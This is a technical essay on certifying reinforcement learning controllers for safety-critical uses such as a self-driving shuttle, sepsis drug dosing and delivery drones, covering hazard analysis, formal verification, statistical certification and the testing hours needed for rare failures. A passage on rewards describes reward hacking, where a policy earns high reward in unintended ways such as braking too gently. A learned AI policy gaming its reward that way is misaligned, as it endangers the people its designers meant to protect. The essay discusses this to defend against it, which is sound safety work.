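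They make an exception for controllers that switch between a few sets of parameters chosen in advance, such as one for low speed and one for high speed. Engineers can check each set by standard methods. These controllers change their behaviour from minute to minute without causing special difficulty, so the problem with runtime learning is that it produces behaviour nobody has examined. Jacklin (2008) makes the same distinction in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*. He writes that aircraft already used such switching to some extent, but that controllers with learning algorithms had not reached commercial deployment after five decades of research, which he attributes to certification.

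### Bounding the consequences

Constraints fixed at design can be useful even if nobody can predict what a controller will do. The pressure release valve on Bragg and Habli's own canister opens at a set pressure whatever made the pressure rise, so the engineer who chose the setting did not need to predict the cause. The equivalent on the shuttle would be a device that limits its speed to 6 metres per second, whatever acceleration its policy outputs.

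Engineers can also put bounds on the learning. Wilkinson and colleagues considered a flight controller whose parameters could change only within preset ranges that guarantee stability and controllability. Stability means, roughly, that disturbances die away instead of growing. If every value in those ranges is safe, engineers don't need to know which values the controller will reach.

Rushby describes a proof of this sort for a design with a conventional part and an adaptive part. One worry about such designs is that two components sharing a task can get in each other's way, and he attributes the crash of an X-15 rocket plane, which killed its pilot, to adaptive control. The proof works by making each part's good behaviour depend on the other's. As long as the adaptation is small, the conventional part keeps the aircraft stable, and as long as the conventional part behaves well, the adaptation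 stays small. (Another option is to put a verified monitor around a learner that nobody has verified.)

Bragg and Habli partly concede the point, writing that engineers might be able to rule out some dangerous behaviour before deployment if they limit learning in prescribed ways. They worry that the same limits could stop the system from learning which action is safest, much as a child who never touches anything hot doesn't learn to avoid it. They may be right, but that is a reason to choose the constraints carefully and doesn't show that constraints can't assure safety.

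How much protection a bound can give depends on the hazard. For the canister, only one quantity matters, it is easy to measure, and opening the valve is nearly always the right response. A speed limiter makes every collision less severe, but it won't stop the shuttle for a child who steps out from behind a van. A device that brakes hard whenever someone might step out would throw standing passengers to the floor several times a trip. To set a good bound, engineers still have to predict the surroundings and the physics, even if they no longer have to predict the policy.

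This is a serious limit for controllers on open roads. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), Rajeev Alur's report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes how control engineers traditionally prove safety, by showing that a system that starts in a set of safe states will stay there. Neural networks and vision systems make this harder to prove. The participants also wanted controllers that can respond to events outside any known safe set. Design constraints can therefore assure safety in some cases, even for systems that learn at runtime, but they plausibly cannot when engineers can't capture a learner's hazards in a few measurable quantities.

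### Does it follow that Safety-II is needed?

Even if design constraints are insufficient for some controller, the case for Safety-II needs a further premise: that a system's ability to adapt can supply the missing assurance, and does so better than the alternatives. Bragg and Habli do not argue for this premise, and other people with much the same concern have reached different conclusions.

Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, observes that standards such as DO-178B work well in conservative fields because they incorporate long experience, but are likely to do less well where innovation outpaces experience. He proposes instead a safety case built around an explicit argument, a familiar tool well before anyone spoke of Safety-II. The US Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) finds that traditional testing will generally be insufficient for autonomous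 systems, especially those whose response to a given input can change over time. It supports a form of licensing based on evidence, with new activities throughout the system's life.

Bragg and Habli give two more reasons for thinking that traditional methods have limited use, but neither fills the gap in their argument. They write that the methods focus mainly on hardware, whereas machine learning is software. Yet their own list of traditional methods includes Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design. They also write that engineers typically use the methods before deployment rather than after. That is a fair criticism of practice, but an organisation could fix it without changing its definition of safety. Aviation already has a guideline, ARP-5150, for assessing safety during commercial operations.

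More seriously, the claim about prediction also counts against Safety-II. An assessor who approves a shuttle because it will adapt successfully is predicting its future behaviour. If nobody can usefully predict the future state of a learning system, the assessor can't make that prediction either. If the claim is only that nobody can foresee each individual action, engineers may still be able to show that the actions will stay within acceptable limits, and a Safety-I case can use that evidence too.

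Bragg and Habli probably mean that engineers should keep collecting evidence while the system runs, since the safety argument they propose includes monitoring and a predefined fail-safe state. But this only changes when the evidence arrives. An engineer can monitor a system for signs of failure and still hold an entirely traditional view of what safety is. Operational evidence also cannot help the first passengers, who board before any exists.

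Tambon and colleagues repeat none of this caution in their review of 217 papers. They recommend considering adaptive approaches because complying with predefined constraints "is not enough". They also report a proposal that assessors certify only a fault recovery system, not the neural network. That proposal depends on a predefined safeguard, and they add that it works only if the safeguard is easier to certify than the network.

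Safety engineers don't have to choose only one approach. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) begins by fitting machine learning into traditional safety engineering, then covers the detection of anomalies and near misses, and ends with continual redesign. Hollnagel would probably approve of Dietterich's description of resilient systems as "poised to adapt", but Dietterich proposes adaptation in addition to the traditional work.

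The better argument for adaptation is that the environment can produce situations designers did not foresee. Warsaw's braking logic was fixed in advance, and its response to 12 tons or 72 knots was predictable, but it failed in a landing its designers had not anticipated. A controller able to adapt might have done better there, whether or not it had learned by reinforcement, but it might also have opened the spoilers in flight on another occasion.

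## Which evidence is missing even when the policy is frozen?

Once a policy is frozen, a test result from March still describes it in June. But engineers normally collect much of their evidence while they write a controller, and no engineer wrote the shuttle's braking behaviour, which it learned through training. They therefore cannot produce some familiar kinds of evidence, and some of what they can easily produce means very little.

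### Tracing and coverage

Developers of safety-critical software trace each requirement to the code that implements it and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. *Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (McDermid and Jia, 2020) lists both as established good practices and notes that standards demand more thorough test coverage where the risk is higher.

For the shuttle with hand-written code, an engineer can trace the requirement "stop before reaching an obstacle" to the line of code that contains the 11 metres. The learned controller's code multiplies sensor readings by weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. An engineer can trace that code to a requirement to run a neural network correctly, but the same code would run a policy that brakes for pedestrians or one that accelerates towards them. The two policies differ in their weights, and no single weight corresponds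 to a requirement.

Structural coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have executed. It is useful for hand-written code because a branch that no test has reached may contain unintended behaviour. A neural network has hardly any branches, so a single drive down an empty road executes practically every line. The shuttle's developers could therefore report nearly complete statement coverage without ever testing the shuttle with a pedestrian.

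They could count the states of the network's units instead. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero, so each unit is either on or off. With 300 such units there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and no programme could test a noticeable fraction of them.

A third option is to check how well the training and test data cover the operational design domain. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, includes this coverage in its list of evidence and recommends traceability only "where applicable". However, the report deals with supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and leaves out reinforcement learning.

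A reinforcement learner has no set of correct answers to test it against, and the situations it meets depend on its own behaviour. A shuttle that brakes late will see more pedestrians at close range than one that brakes early. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, therefore had to reword one of its assurance objectives, whose reference to "training, test and verification data" presupposed supervised learning.

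### Failures without a failed part

Fault trees and failure modes analysis both need separate parts to analyse. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional controller has separate modules for perception, path planning and motor control, so analysts can ask how each might fail. A policy that turns observations directly into actions has no such modules. Analysts can still list the ways the shuttle's brakes and sensors could break. But their entry for the policy would be something like "outputs the wrong acceleration", which is true but doesn't help them find out when that might happen.

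It is also hard to give the policy a failure rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation engineers set numerical limits on how often hardware may fail, but that the guidelines deliberately set none for software and rely on rigorous development to remove mistakes. A frozen network's errors, like those of other software, recur whenever the same input does. Running three identical copies of the shuttle's network would protect passengers if a processor broke, but it would not protect them from a bad policy, because all three copies would make the same mistake at the same time.

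Pai nevertheless defines a failure probability for a frozen network $f$, by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs $x$ that it gets wrong:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \,:\, f(x) \text{ is wrong}} \Pr(x)$$

The failure rate therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the network. Suppose the shuttle's policy fails only when a low sun shines on a wet road, a condition present for one decision in 10,000 in summer and one in 500 in winter. Its failure rate then rises twentyfold from summer to winter, even though its weights have not changed.

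Pai applies the definition to a network that looks for "no entry" signs at airports and warns the pilots. The analysis starts from the limit for a minor failure, one in 1,000 flight hours, and derives a limit of two failures in 10,000 flights for the learned component. This works because each image either contains a sign or doesn't. But the shuttle's acceleration at a given moment often has no single right value, because the harm depends on what the policy does next.

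Requirements-based testing has the same problem, since a tester normally compares each output with an expected one. Imrie and colleagues avoided it by judging whole missions of their delivery vehicle, but they used the wrong statistic for one requirement. The limit of 20 time steps in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but they compared it with the average, 15.51. The average would have been almost the same if the vehicle had spent 5 steps in the zones on four missions in five and 58 on the fifth, even though a fifth of the missions would then have been far over the limit. An assessor needs to know how many missions exceeded 20 steps, which the same trials could have shown.

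### Why a reward is not a safety requirement

The reward is the one thing the engineers wrote down about the policy's purpose, but it doesn't replace a specification. The delivery vehicle earns points for getting closer to its goal. It loses 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision, so the penalty for one collision equals the penalty for 100 steps in unsafe zones. Nothing in the safety requirements implies that ratio. The limit of 20 steps, which came directly from the hazard analysis, doesn't appear in the reward.

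If a policy violates a requirement on a single mission, good behaviour on other missions does not make up for it, whereas it can make up for lost reward by gaining more elsewhere.

A policy can also earn a high reward in a way its designers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues imagine that their vehicle learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which might score well but damage the cargo. Less obviously, the shuttle's deduction for jerky driving could produce a policy that brakes too gently when someone steps into the road, because smooth braking would raise the reward a little on every trip and emergencies would be rare in training.

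### A limit on average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm out of the reward. Engineers define a separate cost $c_t$ for each time step and look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d.$$

The policy should maximize expected return while keeping expected cost at or below $d$. Extra progress can no longer compensate for an expected cost above $d$. This is an improvement and closer to how safety engineers think, but it limits only the average cost across journeys.

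Suppose the cost is the number of seconds that the shuttle spends too close to something to stop in time, and $d$ is 0.5 seconds per journey. One policy drives slightly too close for 0.4 seconds on every journey and never hits anything. Another keeps its distance on 999 of every 1,000 journeys, but on the other it drives towards a pedestrian for 3 seconds and hits them. At 100 journeys a day, that would happen about every ten days. The second policy's average cost is 0.003 seconds per journey, so it satisfies the constraint by a much wider margin than the first.

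Engineers could address this by adding a large cost $C$ for a crash. Because the average can't exceed $d$, crashes could then happen on at most a fraction $d/C$ of journeys. With $C = 100$, the constraint would still allow one crash in 200 journeys. To allow no more than one in 10 million, the engineers would have to set $C$ at 5 million. But a policy that crashes at exactly that rate would most likely complete a million simulated journeys without a crash, leaving the learning program and its developers with no evidence of anything to correct. Imrie and colleagues mention other methods, which limit the probability of a catastrophe directly or reduce the variation between journeys. These express the aim better, but they still depend on estimating the same rare events.

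### When the simulator is wrong

Training by trial and error on a real road would be dangerous and slow, so the shuttle learns in a simulator. Any mistake in the simulator then affects both what the policy learns and the tests of what it has learned.

Suppose the simulated brakes always slow the shuttle by 3 metres per second squared, and the policy has learned to start braking 11 metres from an obstacle, which leaves the same 2 metres to spare as the hand-written rule. On wet leaves the real brakes manage only 2 metres per second squared. After the delay, the shuttle needs 9 metres to stop but has only 8, so it hits the obstacle at 2 metres per second. A million more simulated journeys would not reveal this, and would make the developers more confident that the policy stops in time.

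A reviewer could find the 3 in the hand-written rule's calculation and question it, but in the learned controller the assumption is part of the weights.

Imrie and colleagues set requirements for the simulator as a source of data. It must reproduce the real dynamics accurately, cover the whole operating environment and give the policy the kind of input it will get in service. Training must also return often enough to the situations that matter. Their example leaves out the hardest part because they assume the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot.

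### A safety case built around learning

The method they were testing, AMLAS-RL, is meant to fill these gaps in order. It adapts Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method with roots at the University of York that was designed for supervised learning. Each of its six stages contributes an argument and evidence to the safety case.

| Stage | What engineers produce | What happened with the delivery vehicle |
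|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | safety requirements for the learned component | three requirements, covering arrival, unsafe zones and collisions |
| 2. Requirements | the same requirements in a form that guides learning | no translation needed, because the policy controls the whole vehicle |
| 3. Data management | plans for training, internal testing and verification | random layouts, with a separate team planning the verification |
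| 4. Learning | the reward, the policy and a log of design choices | the policy passed 1,000 internal trials |
| 5. Verification | independent tests and, where possible, formal analysis | the policy failed when it started near an obstacle |
| 6. Deployment | tests in the full system and a log of erroneous behaviour | not reached |

The third stage of AMLAS-RL uses the three plans in place of the data set that supervised learning would need. The developers don't see the verification plan while they build the policy, which turned out to be important because verification revealed a weakness that their own tests had not. In the developers' 1,000 trials, the vehicle reached its goal with energy to spare on 60.2% of missions, against a requirement of 60%, and collided on 7.56%, against a limit of 10%. The verification team ran 500 random trials with similar results. But in the 250 trials that began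 close to an obstacle, the average time in unsafe zones exceeded the limit and the arrival rate fell to 57.6%.

The worked example therefore ends with a rejected policy, which is to the method's credit. But with 250 trials, the margin of error on 57.6% is about 6 percentage points, so the fall in arrivals could be due to chance.

The verification team also used a model checker, a program that calculates whether a mathematical model satisfies a stated property. They simplified the vehicle's situation to a few variables, such as its energy and its distance from the obstacle, and used 5,000 further trials to estimate the probabilities of moving between states. The model checker calculated a 60.4% probability of arrival. The calculation is exact, but its input probabilities are estimates from the same simulator, and 5,000 trials leave a margin of error of more than a percentage point.

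Two of the paper's printed model-checker formulas swap the codes for collision and arrival, so they require the vehicle to collide on at least 60% of missions. This is presumably a slip in the write-up, since the reported results make sense. Any careful reader can find this mistake in the formulas, but not a mistake in the policy's weights.

### Looking for hazards in a learned policy

AMLAS-RL relies on people asking the right questions at each stage, and SAFE-RL provides a list of them. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) arrange 17 questions under three goals: readiness for the real world, risk management and human control. They use questions because a conventional safety case starts by asserting its conclusion, which may encourage engineers to look for supporting evidence and overlook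 problems. Engineers have to back each answer with evidence.

Three specialists tried SAFE-RL on their own projects. The first project kept small drones apart from obstacles and each other, the second planned drone routes to save battery power, and the third controlled small ground vehicles, although the abstract describes all three as small-drone applications. When asked whether the system could detect unfamiliar situations, the first specialist described measuring how far each new observation lies from the training data. The second wrote, "I don't have a complete answer for this", and assumed that the drone would already have a detector. Recording that gap before anyone flies the drone is useful, but SAFE-RL doesn't specify how well a detector has to work, and the study didn't measure whether answering SAFE-RL's questions made any of the three systems safer.

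Senczyszyn and colleagues tested a policy using RL-STPA, their adaptation of Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An STPA analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls the system, then considers how each control action could cause harm. The controller might omit the action, take it when it is not needed, mistime it, or stop it too soon or too late. A policy trained end to end has no internal control structure to draw, so RL-STPA analysts divide the mission into phases instead. They train the policy on the whole mission but test each phase separately, adding disturbances such as sensor noise, delays and wind.

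Their example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest and has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They flew it past a single tree 20 times at each wind speed:

| Wind (metres per second) | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, 90% of flights succeeded. The analysts attributed most of the failures to avoiding action of the wrong strength, and concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second with obstacles that do not vary in size. It is a good idea to turn a weakness into a limit on the operational design domain, but 20 flights can't support this particular limit. One failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate above 20%. The paper also reports that the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree even in still air, which the same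 analysis had listed as a hazard. (Slides from the previous year describe the drone as keeping its distance.)

The analysis did help to improve the policy. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), reports that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. That change is probably too large to be luck, even though each rate comes from only 20 flights.

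Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge several limits of RL-STPA. Experts have to divide the mission into phases by hand. The tests show which conditions are associated with failures, but not why the network fails in them. Most importantly for a safety case, the method can't guarantee that it has found every way a loss could occur, and it may miss problems that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

### The policy that changed drug doses too suddenly

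Two studies on sepsis show in more detail what hazard analysis can change. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Nobody knows the best combination of doses. Researchers had trained a reinforcement learning policy on hospital records to recommend doses, rewarding it for patients' survival and signs of organ recovery.

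Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, started from the clinical work. In their design, a doctor first chooses the doses, then sees the policy's recommendation and makes the final decision. A team of safety engineers, machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant went through each step and asked what would happen if someone omitted it or did it late or incorrectly. One hazard they found was a sudden change in the vasopressor dose. The drug acts within minutes, so a sharp drop can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm.

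They then looked for this hazard in the learned policy. For 756 of 2,160 test patients (35%), the policy would at some point have changed the dose by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute in a single step. That is a jump between no drug and the highest dose band. The doctors who treated these patients made such a change for about 3% of them.

The hazard analysis had traced the problem to causes that engineers could correct. The policy's inputs described the patient's current state but not how far a new dose would depart from the last one, and nothing in training discouraged a jump. The team added the change in dose as an input, and added this term to the function that training minimises:

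$$\lambda \, \max\left(|V_{\text{change}}| - 0.75,\; 0\right)$$

Here $V_{\text{change}}$ is the difference between the recommended dose and the previous one, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Changes of up to 0.75 carry no penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the size of the change. After retraining, 170 patients (8%) would have had a sudden change, a reduction of 77.5%.

This is probably the best evidence that familiar hazard analysis still works on a learned policy. The analysis began with harm to a patient and ended with a specific change to the training and a measured effect. The team's claim to have met its requirement is weaker, because the requirement was only that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice", without a number, and 8% is still nearly three times the doctors' rate.

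*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same work, also shows that reward is weak evidence of safety. It estimated from the records how much reward each policy would earn, and the original policy appeared to do better than the safer one. Engineers who chose between them by this estimate would have kept the sudden changes.

A second group, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), obtained a much smaller improvement with a related system called the AI Clinician. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* examines that system for four hazards, such as leaving low blood pressure untreated or giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose pressure was already high. At 984,269 decision points in the records, doctors made 21,489 decisions that met the definition of unsafe, and the original AI Clinician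 would have made 20,079. After the researchers added a 30-point penalty for such decisions, a size they found by trial and error, the AI Clinician's total fell by about 6%, to 18,929.

None of the four hazards was a sudden change of dose, so a safety case based on this list would not cover the problem that Jia and colleagues found in a closely related policy. Even the comparison with doctors is uncertain, since the records may not contain a doctor's good reason for an "unsafe" decision. Both groups worked only with past records, which can't show what would have happened to a patient who received a different dose.

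### What a proof about a network proves

Tests and records cover only some of the situations a policy could meet. Formal verification can cover all of them within a stated range. A very small controller shows how. Suppose the shuttle's acceleration $a$ depends only on the gap $g$ to the obstacle ahead, through a network with two ReLUs:

$$a = -3 + 0.3\max(0,\, g-5) - 0.3\max(0,\, g-15)$$

The engineers want to prove that the shuttle brakes at 1 metre per second squared or more whenever the gap is 11 metres or less. Each of the two ReLUs is either on or off, which gives four combinations. The second switches on only above 15 metres, so only two combinations are possible within the range. Up to 5 metres, both are off and $a$ is −3. Between 5 and 11 metres, the first is on and $a$ rises in a straight line from −3 to −1.2. The shuttle therefore brakes hard enough at every gap in the range, including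 gaps that nobody has tested.

The same method works for larger networks, but the number of combinations doubles with each ReLU. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that avoids checking most of them. It first solves the linear equations without the on-off conditions, then corrects the units whose values violate those conditions, and splits the problem into separate cases only when necessary. The program can find an input that violates the property, which gives engineers a counterexample to study, or prove that no such input exists.

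The test case was an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes it as a family of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The networks learned by imitating a table of precomputed advice rather than from rewards, but this doesn't affect verification, which uses only the finished weights. The researchers checked ten properties, including that the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

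A proof of this kind is stronger than any number of tests, but it covers only the property someone thought to state, and only for a single decision. To prove that two aircraft never collide, engineers would also have to model how the aircraft move and follow the decisions through time. To prove any property, they must be able to describe the dangerous situation in terms of the network's inputs, which is easy when the inputs are distances and speeds. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing, but nobody has a formula that identifies every possible image of a child stepping into the road.

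### Certifying a policy from a sample

Statistical certification doesn't need such a formula. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether to deploy a finished policy, reject it, or abstain and leave a conventional controller in charge, and tests it on simulations of a paper mill and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical plant model.

The operator begins with a "deployment contract", which describes how often various disturbances are expected in service. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the scenarios drawn from this contract. The procedure then has three steps:

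1. It searches for the conditions in which the policy starts to fail, concentrating on those that are likely under the contract.
2. A separate network uses the results to predict the policy's risk of failure. The procedure adds a safety margin to the prediction, based on how badly the network underestimated the risk of 500 other policies.
3. It approves the policy if the prediction plus the margin is at most 5%, rejects it if the prediction alone is above 5%, and otherwise abstains.

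If the margin were 2 percentage points, for example, the procedure would pass a policy with a predicted risk of 2%, fail one with a risk of 8%, and abstain on one with a risk of 4%.

In the experiments, 4.4% of the approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method, and the procedure reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies. The mathematical guarantee is looser, limiting the probability that a policy is both approved and unsafe to 10%. If the procedure examined 100 policies and approved only 20, the guarantee would allow 10 of those 20 to be unsafe. The experimental results were much better, but an assessor can't treat them as guaranteed.

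The guarantee also assumes that the new policy is like a random draw from the same pool as the 500 calibration policies. Developers who train 50 policies and submit the best one break this assumption, and Jang and colleagues list selection bias among the violations. The scenarios used for calibration must also be separate from those used in the search, and the contract must match actual operating conditions. When conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 19.4%, or to 9.2% if the operator kept recalibrating.

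In the paper mill, what counts as "unsafe" depends partly on whether the paper has the right weight and moisture. A policy that fails in almost 5% of scenarios may be acceptable when the result is a bad batch of paper, but not when the shuttle is approaching a pedestrian. Jang and colleagues write that DEPLOY-RL should not replace the certification regimes for aviation or medical devices.

### How much can the safety case claim?

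For a frozen policy, engineers can now build a recognisably Safety-I safety case. They can derive requirements from hazards, test the policy where it is most likely to fail, and retrain it when it does. They can also prove a few critical properties and restrict the policy to conditions where it has performed well. None of this requires a new definition of safety, so Bragg and Habli's conclusion about traditional methods is too strong for frozen policies.

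These methods can't restore the readable link between a requirement and the behaviour meant to satisfy it. Developers have to measure the behaviour instead, which works well only for failures common enough to count. McDermid and Jia note that safety standards often allow one dangerous failure in 10 million operating hours, whereas machine learning developers often accept error rates of a few per cent. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the shuttle meets the stricter target, its developers would need about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 100 shuttles running 10 hours a day would take 82 years to accumulate those hours. If the developers retrained the policy during that time, they would have to justify counting the earlier hours.

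Whether methods like these can support an adequate safety case for a frozen policy depends mainly on how much the policy has to guarantee by itself. They could be enough for a policy that advises a doctor or controls the moisture of paper, provided the tests are larger than most published so far, but probably not for one that alone decides whether a shuttle stops for a pedestrian. McDermid and Jia point out that the strict targets apply to whole systems, not single algorithms, so the shuttle's designers could assign part of the task to an independent safeguard and demand less of the policy.

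## What changes when the policy keeps learning in service?

If the shuttle learns every night, an assessor has examined only the policy it used on its first day.

Existing procedures are designed for finished products. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) surveyed adaptive and intelligent algorithms for NASA and looked for the certification gaps in each kind. Like Wilkinson and colleagues, they say that civil aviation certification relies on engineers completely specifying and verifying a system's behaviour before operation. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* attributes part of the difficulty of certifying adaptive systems to the requirements-based tests in DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, which are based on the assumption that software doesn't adapt.

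Robots that work beside people raise the same difficulty. In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) describe a draft international specification that called for the robot's hardware, software, workplace and task to be in final form before anyone analysed the hazards. A robot that learns new tasks on the factory floor can't meet that condition. They conclude that each newly learnt task needs its own assurance, and so does the process of learning it.

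Learning from a safe demonstration doesn't guarantee safe behavior either. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstrator. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the human's because its hand and grip were different. A safety assessment of the demonstration might therefore not apply to the behavior the robot learned.

### How long must each policy drive?

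Suppose that a policy causes dangerous failures at a constant average rate of $r$ per hour. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), start from a program that has a small, constant probability $p$ of failing on each input. If it receives $K$ inputs an hour, the probability that it runs for $t$ hours without a failure is

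$$(1-p)^{Kt} \approx e^{-Kpt} = e^{-rt}, \quad \text{with } r = Kp.$$

Developers who want to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$ need a long enough test. It has to be so long that a policy with a rate of exactly $r$ would get through it without a failure only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-rt} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure per million hours takes about 3 million hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 100 shuttles running 10 hours a day would need just over eight years to accumulate those hours.

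Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for about 10 billion hours on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see one. This problem applies to all software and was known long before anyone proposed to fly a learned policy.

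Their calculation assumes that $p$ stays the same. In a footnote, they conclude that the analysis becomes even harder if it changes. Testers would have to estimate the failure rate separately for each point in the mission, with the system in an internal state it might have reached by then. For a shuttle that learns in service, the mission is its whole working life, and its internal state includes everything it has learned. To put a test shuttle into the state it will reach next March, the testers would need to know what it will meet on the road before then.

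Now suppose that the fleet pools its experience and installs a new policy every night, so each policy drives for only 1,000 hours. If a policy has no failures that day, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours, a bound 3,000 times the limit.

It is tempting to add the days together. If policy $i$ has failure rate $r_i$ and drives for $t_i$ hours, the probability that the fleet gets through all $n$ policies without a failure is

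$$e^{-(r_1 t_1 + r_2 t_2 + \dots + r_n t_n)}.$$

So 3 million failure-free hours, spread over 3,000 nightly policies, support a claim about the average failure rate of those policies, but a much weaker claim about any one of them. Suppose that 2,999 of them never fail and the other fails on average every 1,000 hours, a thousand times the allowed rate. That policy would have a 37% chance of getting through its only day without a failure, and the average over all 3,000 would be one failure in 3 million hours, well within the limit.

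The record of earlier policies sets no upper limit on how often policy 3,001 will fail. To use it as evidence about that policy, the developers need to justify another assumption, such as that the new policy will fail no more often than the earlier ones did on average.

### Borrowing evidence from earlier versions

Software engineers have tried something similar with programs they repair. A reliability growth model fits a trend to the failure record of a program's successive versions and predicts how often the newest version will fail. Butler and Finelli apply such a model to an experiment by two other researchers, in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, about 11% after they had removed two, and 0.08% after six. The logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly linearly with the number of bugs removed.

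Butler and Finelli extend that line down to the aviation target and calculate that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it. The last bug would cause so few failures that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. The trend therefore doesn't save enough testing to matter, even if one trusts it far beyond the data.

There is less reason to expect a trend in the failure rate when a policy keeps learning than when programmers repair software. A programmer who repairs a bug has found a fault and usually leaves most of the program alone, although repairs sometimes introduce new bugs. A learning update adjusts many weights at once to raise the expected return. The new policy may be better on average, and the failure rate may fall for a while, but the update can still make braking worse in some rare situation.

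### How small would a change have to be?

The developers might instead argue that tomorrow's policy is almost the same as today's. How close would the two have to be?

Suppose a policy chooses its actions at random with certain probabilities. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, in any state, between the probabilities that the old and new policies give to the same set of actions. Mathematicians call this measure total variation. If the old policy brakes hard 98% of the time in some state and the new one 97%, and both otherwise brake gently, they differ by 0.01 in that state.

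Two hypothetical copies of the shuttle make the same journey, one with each policy. They encounter the same pedestrians and the same chance events.

1. At the first decision, the random draws can be matched so that the two shuttles choose the same action with probability at least $1-\delta$.
2. If they do, both end up in the same state, and the same reasoning applies to the next decision.
3. The probability that they agree on all $H$ decisions is therefore at least $(1-\delta)^H$.
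4. If they agree throughout, either both fail or neither does. The probability of failure can therefore differ only by as much as the probability that they disagree somewhere:

$$|P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}}| \;\le\; 1-(1-\delta)^H \;\le\; H\delta.$$

The shuttle makes ten decisions a second, so $H$ is 36,000 for an hour's driving. To guarantee that the hourly failure probability changes by less than one in a million, $\delta$ has to be below $10^{-6}/36{,}000$, or about 3 in 100 billion. An update that shifted the probabilities by one in 1,000 would give a bound of $H\delta = 36$, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

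This bound is a worst case. It allows for every disagreement ending in a crash, whereas a tenth of a second of slightly gentler braking usually makes no difference. An update that exceeded the bound by a factor of a million might still be safe, but the developers would have to show by other means that the disagreements are harmless.

The same measure is even cruder for deterministic policies, because $\delta$ in a given state is 0 if the two policies choose the same acceleration and 1 if they choose different ones, even if the accelerations differ only slightly. The two policies behave identically until the shuttle reaches a state in which they differ. If the old policy has probability $q$ of reaching such a state within an hour, the hourly failure probability can therefore change by at most $q$.

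Unlike the first bound, this one is sometimes useful. Suppose engineers leave the old network unchanged and add a braking rule that takes over only on wet leaves. On journeys without wet leaves, the new controller does exactly what the old one did, so the evidence about those journeys still holds. The engineers can concentrate their new tests on journeys with wet leaves, and can replay the fleet's recordings to count how often the new rule would have taken over.

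Ordinary learning updates rarely have this form. They adjust weights that the network uses in nearly every situation, so the new acceleration nearly always differs slightly from the old one, and $q$ is close to 1. If engineers chose to ignore differences below, say, 0.01 metres per second squared, they would have to show that thousands of ignored differences don't add up to a different journey, which requires an argument about how the vehicle moves.

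Even a small $q$ can be too large. If the two policies differ only when a pedestrian steps out at close range, and that happens once in 1,000 hours, the change could add up to one failure per 1,000 hours. That is a thousand times the limit, even though the policies would look identical on almost every recording.

### Exploration, forgetting and feedback

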